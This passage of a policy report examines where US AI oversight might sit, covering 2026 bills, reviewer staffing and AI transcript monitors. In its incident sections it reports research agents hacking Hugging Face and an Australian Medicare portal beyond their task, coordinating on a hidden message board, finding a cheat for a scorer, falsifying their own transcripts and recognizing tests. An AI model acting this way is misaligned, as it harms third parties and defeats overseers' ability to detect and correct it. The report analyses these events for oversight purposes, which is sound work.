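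The objection that congressional staff raised to splitting the AEC in the 1950s applies even more strongly to AI. By the time Congress created the NRC, the AEC had spent twenty years building a regulatory staff that the new agency could take over. An independent American AI agency would start with CAISI's small staff at best, and would have to persuade those people to join.

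## Bills in Congress that would place AI oversight elsewhere

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed that a federal body license the most advanced AI models, and they suggested four places to put it. Their letter and framework dealt only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

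Developers would notify the body before training a frontier model, which the senators defined partly by the use of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would also need a license to release it. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers.

One possible host was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It could use each department's experts and keep the departments in touch. A second option was the Commerce Department, which could use NIST and its export control bureau, BIS. A third was the Energy Department, which had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information. The last option was a new agency, because the risks from frontier models don't fit neatly into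 any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The senators didn't rank these options. They wanted the body, wherever it was placed, to include AI scientists and engineers as well as specialists in fields such as biosecurity, possibly on loan from other agencies.

By December 2024 they had settled on Commerce. With Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office there. The White House would have nominated an under secretary to lead it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce*. Under secretaries also head NIST and BIS, so the office would have ranked much higher than CAISI, which sits inside NIST. The bill expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the senators introduced it on December 19.

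### Four later proposals

Three of the four main proposals since then would keep at least part of AI oversight in the Commerce Department. The proposals differ more in the powers they would give the government than in where they would place oversight.

| Proposal | Host | Powers | Deadlines | Money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developers must take part in testing or pay at least $1 million a day | Program within 90 days of enactment; plan for permanent oversight within 360 | None | With the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
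| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, inside NIST | Voluntary testing, no regulatory power | Center within 60 days of enactment | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | Licenses the private auditors that large developers must hire | Audits every six months | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Draft; sponsors introduced one part as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 |
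| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes the rules, the NSA tests | Compulsory review before release | 30 days per review, plus a possible 30 | None reported | Introduced November 10, 2026; with two House committees |

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer would have to hand over everything the department requested before releasing the model, but could release it even if it did very poorly in testing.

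The department would use the results to advise Congress on options for permanent oversight, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the program a de facto regulatory scheme because of its fines for withholding information, and expects it to become an active one.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish CAISI in statute, which no current law does. Under the June 16 text, the center's director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy, and could publish evaluations and send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The role in policymaking would be a real gain, since CAISI was missing from Politico's list of officials who shaped the first response to Mythos. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed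 term and no limits on dismissal, so the White House could still remove a director it disliked, as happened to Collin Burns.

The bill would also bar any government from regulating developers on the basis of information they give the center. Companies would probably share more as a result. But it isn't clear whether "information" includes what CAISI's testers discover about a model a company has lent them. If it does, Lutnick might not be able to use an alarming CAISI result as grounds for restricting that model.

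The bill says the secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, which allows a study but doesn't require one, although Transformer reported that the bill calls for it. The committee kept "may" in the substitute text it adopted (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The study would consider only moving CAISI to another agency in Commerce or a new one created there, not to the Energy, War or State Departments.

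The committee mainly debated money when it considered the bill. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it, along with another to lift the limit of 15 technical experts whom the center could hire outside the normal pay rules. He conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount of money or number of experts. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

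Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would give CAISI $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute's 2026 budget. But CAISI would also have to license and supervise private auditors, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* lists developing security standards, evaluating AI systems and monitoring AI progress among the agency's other duties.

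The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors then introduced the sections on frontier developers separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### One model under the American AI Security Act

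Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to new models and information about their training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would then check the models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

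The NSA has until March 31 to finish, or until April 30 if it takes the single extension. If it finishes in time, the developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Suppose the NSA assigns forty people, and they run 3,000 tests to look for a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs. Reading the transcripts takes 10,000 working hours, or about 44 days for the team. They miss the March 31 deadline, take the extension and finish around April 14. That leaves sixteen days to run the tests, agree on what the results mean and write the recommendations, which is tight but possible.

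If a rival submits its own model on the same day and the team reads the two sets of transcripts one after the other, the team will finish the second set around May 28, four weeks late. The rival can release its model at the start of May, even if the unread transcripts contain evidence that it is dangerous.

The team could instead meet every deadline by reading fewer transcripts per model. With five models to review in the same 60 days, it could read about 820 transcripts for each. The chance of seeing the one-in-a-thousand behavior at least once would fall from 95% to 56%. Every review would still be officially complete, and the public might never learn how few transcripts the team had read.

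The required staff depends on how often developers submit models. A substantial modification also triggers a review, so one developer might easily need six reviews a year. Five such developers would need thirty, and a full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year:

30 × 10,000 / 2,080 ≈ 144 people

This figure counts only reading and assumes no holidays or sick leave, yet it is more than twice CAISI's whole staff. The NSA is far larger, but outsiders don't know how many of its people can test a frontier model or how many it would spare from other work.

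Under this bill, a compulsory review has force only if there are enough testers to finish it by the deadline. An administration that disliked the reviews could understaff the team and let the deadlines pass, without asking Congress to repeal anything. Barring the sale of any model until the NSA had finished would prevent this, but a staff shortage would then keep models off the market indefinitely. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids both problems because release doesn't depend on a finished test, but the test might therefore come too late to affect the release.

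### Energy's laboratories

The main argument for placing AI oversight in the Energy Department is its capacity. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier bill from Senator Joe Manchin, cites in its findings more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at 17 national laboratories. The department's nuclear weapons program runs classified and unclassified supercomputers. If a model gave a plausible answer about weapons material, a tester there could ask a weapons scientist whether it was right without having to arrange a clearance.

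The main objection to giving the Department of Energy oversight of AI is that it would be judging a technology it is trying to promote. Manchin's bill gives the department a leading role in using AI for national security, science and energy, and the department already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It also inherited the research and development side of the former Atomic Energy Commission.

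The 40,000 people also have other jobs. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill authorizes no money, so testers would have to come from existing programs, and laboratory directors are rarely willing to give up good scientists.

But the laboratories could also help a body in another department. The 2024 framework suggested borrowing specialists, and the Great American AI Act draft would have Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a shared program for evaluating AI systems. This would keep much of Energy's advantage without giving it the final say. It would depend on a firm agreement about how many people the laboratories must lend, because a department under pressure tends to put its own work first.

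### War and State

The War Department can influence AI developers as a customer. In September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, which would require large AI contractors to report their security measures and any theft of or tampering with their models. Contractors would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in AI contracts, if they or the developers of the models they use spend heavily on AI research.

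Overseeing AI through War Department contracts would be faster than creating a general regulator, because a company that wants a contract has to accept its terms. But the terms wouldn't apply to a developer that doesn't sell to the department, directly or through a contractor. The department could also choose which companies to oversee based on its own interests. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies but left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models.

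The State Department's strength is diplomacy, which matters because frontier models cross borders. The senators who wrote the 2024 framework wanted it to be the basis for international coordination. State could negotiate for countries to accept each other's tests, or for notice when a foreign model gets out of control. It would still need someone else to test the models. It would also have its own mission conflict, since an official seeking an agreement with a foreign government might not want to publish an embarrassing finding about that country's leading model.

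### A new agency

None of the four proposals would create a standalone agency. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would ask the energy secretary to advise on whether one is necessary. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary study an agency "of the Department", but that agency would still answer to the secretary.

A new agency could cover cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control together, without fitting them around a ministry's older duties. It would also have no contracts to protect and no industry to promote. The main objection is that, even after Congress passed a law, developers would release many models while the agency was still finding offices, staff and secure computers.

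An interagency committee would be quicker to set up because it would draw on existing agencies, but it would probably be the weakest of the four options from 2024 unless it had its own testers. Committee members have full-time jobs elsewhere, and when several departments share responsibility for a late review, each can blame the others. Executive Order 14409 already carries this risk because it divides its work among several agencies.

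### Licensed private auditors

Under the Great American AI Act draft, large developers would hire "independent verification organizations", private testing firms that CAISI licenses and supervises. These firms could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and the government would not have to run every test itself. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies subject to the audits. Two audits a year for each would come to eight, few enough for even a small CAISI to review closely.

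But a developer might release three models in the six months between audits, and the auditors might not examine the second until customers had used it for months. As Transformer describes the draft, a developer also wouldn't have to follow its auditor's recommendations, so somebody else would have to act on the findings.

The main objection, as with Boeing's representatives, is that the auditors may not be independent, since an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, the Commerce Department would know who owns the auditors, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether they remain independent of AI developers. These measures are sensible, but with yearly reports, Congress would learn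 about a captured auditor only after the auditor had approved several models. Random second tests by CAISI would catch a lenient auditor sooner, if CAISI had enough staff to do them.

Gottheimer raised a different objection in November, saying that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about clearances for now, though the government could clear some auditors, as it does with defense contractors. His point about capacity is weaker, because the government is short of testers too. Private firms might train more, but at first they would mostly compete with CAISI for the same few people.

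Auditors would probably improve ordinary tests of safeguards and checks on whether a company follows its own safety plan. But tests that need secret knowledge of weapons would have to stay with officials or cleared contractors.

### After the elections

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Lau and colleagues also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. None of the four proposals appears to have passed either chamber by early December. The bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and send them back through committee.

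The new majority most clearly improves the prospects of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

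The president, whose June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, is another obstacle to a compulsory system. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The AI Security and Innovation Act has an easier path because it has support from both parties and would create no regulator.

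Committee jurisdiction complicates decisions about where to place AI oversight. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and its AI bills give the new work to NIST. According to the committee, a bill it approved in June would set up a voluntary program at NIST to collect reports of AI flaws and failures. In November, members of the House Homeland Security Committee proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and placed it in CISA, which their committee oversees (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). NIST and the board could end up asking the same company about the same failure.

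The optional study of moving CAISI has a similar limit. The commerce secretary would send it to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which already oversee the center's parent agency. Neither committee would have much reason to press for moving the work outside its jurisdiction. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had the same problem. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which would have to approve a testing program in a department that another committee oversees. The bill had not advanced further by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

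The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and either can hold it up. A special committee on AI could settle some of these disputes, but several incoming House committee leaders oppose one. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't taken a position on a joint committee.

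## What human staff can detect: the AI agent incidents of 2026

Under the American AI Security Act, officials would look for dangers in a model before its release. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what people notice when AI agents misbehave, and how long they take to notice it. In both, agents that OpenAI was running internally got into another organization's computers, and OpenAI's staff worked out what had happened only afterwards. The Australian government, one of the victims, learned of the intrusion from an email almost twelve weeks later.

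### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

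OpenAI's technical report on the incident has enough dates to show who noticed what.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents did both again in later tests |
| June 27 | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Agents in an ExploitGym test scanning the network and using a message board | Staff advised that the test could continue |
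| July 5 | Incident responders, after an outage and another alert | An administrator-level takeover of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, then resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | A break-in to its own systems | Hugging Face announced it publicly |
| July 19 | OpenAI staff, after an automatic alert | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face |
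| July 20 | Staff at both companies | Both had found the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved and began containment |

OpenAI began responding six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, because the agents were attacking its own computers. It had contacted Hugging Face about the announcement on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI finally learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already done.

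CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more worrying for an oversight body. On June 27, the on-call staff traced the alert to the right test and saw the message board, but still let the test run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. More people watching would not necessarily have helped, because those watching saw real problems but either misjudged them or didn't get the information to those in charge.

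OpenAI mentions no government body in its account of the detection and its first response. Hugging Face found the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised the alerts, and the two companies worked out the connection between the break-in and the alerts. None of these steps depended on a government, though one may have heard about the incident privately.

CAISI had tested GPT-5.6, one of the two models, shortly before the break-in. But a pre-release test shows how a model behaves when the government runs it, and these agents were running inside the company without their usual safeguards. The research model was not being prepared for release, so it would not have prompted a review.

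### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

OpenAI investigated the incident with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, an independent organization that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

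OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on July 8, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it by the end of July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

If a person spends one minute on each item, reading the board takes

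70,000 / 60 ≈ 1,167 hours

or 29 working weeks of 40 hours, almost seven times the 30-day maximum in the voluntary American framework. The three investigators had 144 hours between them if they worked eight-hour days during their visits, about an eighth of the time needed.

A team of forty could read the whole board in four working days, so a well-staffed oversight body that arrived afterwards could get through the messages. Keeping up as the agents posted would have been much harder. They averaged about nine items a minute, day and night, for more than five days. At a minute per item, nine or ten people would have had to be reading at all times, which takes about forty staff working shifts over a full week. Monitoring one message board at one company would therefore have occupied the entire team, and posting peaked well above the average on July 11.

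One minute is also a low estimate of the time needed to read each message, because many were folder names made of run-together capitals, abbreviations and task numbers. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name. That agent had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

The messages show what the agents told each other, and the transcripts show what they did and why. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts but kept their length confidential. If each had 50,000 words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take another 4,333 hours. One person working full time would need 32 years to read transcripts of that length from 20,000 agents, which is a low estimate for "tens of thousands".

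Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". For a single incident, they used about $400,000 in free computing credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

The outside investigators also had to accept OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which were July 7 to 13 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The terms excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents, but the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the warnings in May and June.

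### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, after the site had refused it some information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

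Nobody noticed the incident until OpenAI found it in a review of past agent activity, which the company started after the Hugging Face break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges by date the emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which show how long each stage took.

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
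| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days |

The first two stages total 83 days, counting from June 19, the date in Canberra, to September 10. The usual dates give 84 days because they start from June 18, the date in America.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. It also quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that attackers now exploit a newly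 detected flaw within about ten hours, compared with two and a half years in the past. At that speed, attackers can exploit a flaw before staff read the email reporting it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but it was last in the notification chain because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia told it first.

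### Tests that models outgrow

Even if people could read faster, they would still have to judge what they read. Test scores can make judging easier, but they stop being informative once models get too good for the test.

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. An official could learn from this that the model was very capable, but not whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. If the next model also solved nearly every task, its score would look similar even if it could carry out much longer attacks.

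The remedy is to write longer tasks, which takes a lot of skilled labor. Suppose testers want 50 tasks that each take an expert 100 hours, and ask three experts to attempt each one to check the estimate:

50 × 100 × 3 = 15,000 hours

That is about seven years of work for one person, and models may outgrow the new tasks before anyone finishes timing them.

Difficult tests are also hard to check for mistakes. Some tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark were unintentionally impossible because the software flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received one of these tasks.

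*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked for any task. They did not use it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. The investigators believe OpenAI had not built that check, so the cheat would have earned a pass. If the agents had used it, an official who saw only the scores would have thought the model had solved the tasks. That mistake matters because a model that cheats calls for better control of the model, while a model that can solve the tasks calls for better protection of the software it can attack.

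### Models that recognize a test

The agents' expectation about the scorer points to a second difficulty. A model that recognizes a test can adapt to what it expects the examiner to look for, or deliberately do worse, as in the industry reports TC260 cites.

In July the agents went further. They researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and some made a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All were small, and the agents meant to deceive an automatic scorer rather than a government, but an official reading such a transcript would see the same false command.

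Test recognition also increases the number of runs testers need. Catching a one-in-a-thousand behavior normally takes 3,000 runs. If the model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, the behavior appears only once in 10,000 runs, and testers need about 30,000. Reading that many 50,000-word transcripts takes 100,000 hours. If the model recognizes every test, no number of runs is enough.

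Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but doing so can create new dangers, as the UK institute found when it connected agents to the live internet.

Investigators can also read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. These notes were the best evidence of motive in the Hugging Face case, since they show agents joining the attack while recognizing that it was outside their task. They are useful only as long as models write down what drives their actions. Developers also treat them as trade secrets. OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty direct excerpts, though the investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred.

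### Judging an agent's intermediate steps

Most benchmarks grade the outcome of a run, such as whether the agent retrieved the hidden text. In both incidents, the problem was in the intermediate steps, and there is no standard method for assessing those.

Many of the steps look innocent on their own, because agents routinely create folders, install software and look up public web pages. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had first used it in the ordinary way, and Marles said that its contacts with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". To see where an agent stopped complying, a reader has to know what it was allowed to do at each point and follow the sequence closely.

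The on-call staff on June 27 had to make this kind of judgment without an agreed rule. Wijk and colleagues had to invent their own categories for the messages. They merged attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs because their AI classifier was so poor at telling the two apart. Another team might sort the same messages differently and judge their seriousness differently.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes the questions METR has proposed for future investigations. They include whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether training had rewarded the behavior. Investigators would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they would have to run new experiments to find out, because transcripts can't show this. METR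 acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a government with 30 days for a whole review might not finish one.

A cruder standard could still help. Developers and governments could agree on a short list of actions that always stop a run, such as an agent using credentials nobody gave it, contacting an unapproved system, or altering its own log. Staff with such a list would have had less to decide on June 27. The list would have to stay short, because staff who get too many false alarms will start to ignore them. OpenAI argues that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself, for example, so stopping every run that involves it could cause false alarms.

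### Reporting in place of reading

Aviation officials can oversee airlines without watching every flight. They rely on airlines to keep records and report incidents, and they investigate the serious incidents. An AI oversight body could work the same way, with the developer searching its own records and the body reading only what the developer reports.

Australia is moving toward such a system. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting it creates no duty to report yet and sets no start date. The government has also not published the review's findings,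 so the public can't see why government systems missed the breach.

Albanese plans a new regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large fines, under a bill due to reach parliament in 2027. Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* reports that, at hearings in October, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a legal duty to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary.

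The Medicare incident is good evidence for record-keeping. OpenAI could find a June break-in in August only because it had kept the records, and it searched billions of runs, more than any government staff could have read. A reporting deadline would also have helped. If the 72-hour deadline in Banks and Gillibrand's bill had applied to OpenAI from August 12, Australia would have known by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in.

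The reporting deadline runs only from when the company notices an incident, however, so its usefulness depends on the company noticing in time, as the Hugging Face case shows. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and announced it the next day, so a 72-hour rule for confirmed attacks would have changed nothing. A rule that also covered near misses might have made a difference. OpenAI found the takeover of its own server on July 5, so a report within 72 hours would have reached officials by July 8, three days before the break-in, and they could have asked why hacking tests had already resumed. This assumes that the company's staff would have recognized the takeover as reportable, but a week earlier their colleagues had not seen a need even to stop a test.

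Requiring victims to report incidents would reveal different cases than requiring developers to report them. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible, but Services Australia did not know anything had happened. Under a law that covered only developers or only victims, the government would have missed one of the two incidents or learned about it late.

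The records also have to be complete and accurate. Some of the July transcripts contained false commands, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data the investigators received. Developers could store logs where agents can't tamper with them. That wouldn't make a company look for problems, though, and a duty to report what it finds can give it a reason to look less. Australia's proposed protection for prompt reports would reduce that incentive, but a company might still fear the publicity.

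Someone in government must also read the reports and be able to challenge them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of the METR report on the online forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms too restrictive and wanted a law forcing companies to accept independent investigators when an incident is serious enough, with access like that of the American board that investigates air crashes. Wijk and colleagues admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them again.

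Relying on company reports is still a better use of a few hundred officials' time than trying to read everything, provided they also check material that companies don't choose to send. Reading random transcripts would be a poor way to check. If officials read 300 and found no problems, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one run in a hundred contained one, so almost ten million runs in a billion could still contain problems. They would do better to request the alerts that a company's staff had reviewed and dismissed, which at OpenAI would have included the alert of June 27.

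## AI tools that help officials oversee AI

Government testers already use AI models to read transcripts that people don't have time to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the center had run too many tests on too many models for its staff to search every transcript for cheating. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a similar workload of thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long.

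An AI monitor is a model that reads transcripts or activity records and flags those a person should check. An AI grader is a model that marks another model's answers to test questions. Both can make mistakes, so an oversight body needs to know how often they do and whether the mistakes favor particular companies.

### Software for running tests and reading transcripts

UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free platform for testing AI models, which CAISI also uses. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists support for AI graders among Inspect's functions. A simple program can check whether an agent found the right piece of hidden text, but it can't judge whether a page of laboratory advice would help a beginner. An AI grader can attempt this if the testers give it a rubric, a written description of what each mark means.

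UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs later built Inspect Scout, a tool that searches transcripts. CAISI, the American center, helped design some of its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Testers write "scanners" that each look for one kind of event. The tool comes with scanners for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected that it is in a test, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. UK AISI has since released Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

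*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, shows how to build a scanner for AI transcripts. In its example, agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and did worse than expected. In some transcripts, agents declined steps they described as too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. So the researchers gave an AI model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had it classify whole transcripts.

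Dubois and colleagues tested the scanner on 400 samples. It put 99.0% in the right category, and its F1 score for telling refusals from other transcripts was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of actual refusals found, and 1 is perfect. These results are excellent, but the task was easy because an agent that refuses usually makes it obvious. A single researcher supplied the correct labels. The guide names both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so readers can't tell which one produced these results. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that scanners detect explicit signs of misconduct better than subtle ones.

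CAISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had passed a test by cheating. NIST reports that agents looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs on one set of coding tasks, and crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw in at least 4.8% of runs on a set of hacking tasks.

In response to these findings, CAISI took coding tests offline and limited hacking tests to approved websites. It also found that some of its instructions had been unclear or too strict. One rule had barred agents from looking up any additional information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally download the software and inspect it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that clearer rules reduced false alarms because they gave the monitor a better standard to apply.

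### The Food and Drug Administration's assistant

Other regulators use AI for more general office work. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its employees, including scientific reviewers and investigators. Elsa summarizes documents and helps them review clinical trial plans.

FDA employees disagreed about Elsa, the agency's AI tool, from the start. Some considered it accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). Agency officials then claimed that Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent facts, when staff used it on document libraries, according to RAPS. A month later, Shryock reported internal complaints about fabricated information (2025, *FDA’s new AI tool “Elsa” faces accuracy concerns despite commissioner’s high hopes*). The law firm Fox Rothschild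 notes that Elsa had reportedly cited studies that don't exist. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, conceded that Elsa could hallucinate but stressed that staff didn't have to use it.

The officials' claim could still be true if the invented studies appeared when staff asked questions without supplying documents. But an expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* warned that such models can hallucinate even when summarizing a document. BioSpace found it unclear whether the FDA had an effective way to measure Elsa's accuracy. The agency relies on its reviewers to verify citations.

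The FDA switched Elsa to a different underlying model in March 2026 and released version 4.0 in May. The new version can analyze data and run custom agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA launched it alongside a platform that combines more than 40 data sources. The agency says some tasks now take six minutes instead of two or three days. This figure means little without an error rate, because a reviewer who has to check every citation may need most of an afternoon.

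Elsa's mistakes can harm the public, but there is no obvious reason they would favor a particular drug company. An AI oversight body can't assume that its own tools' mistakes won't favor a particular AI company, because a company it oversees may have made the tools.

### How an AI monitor works

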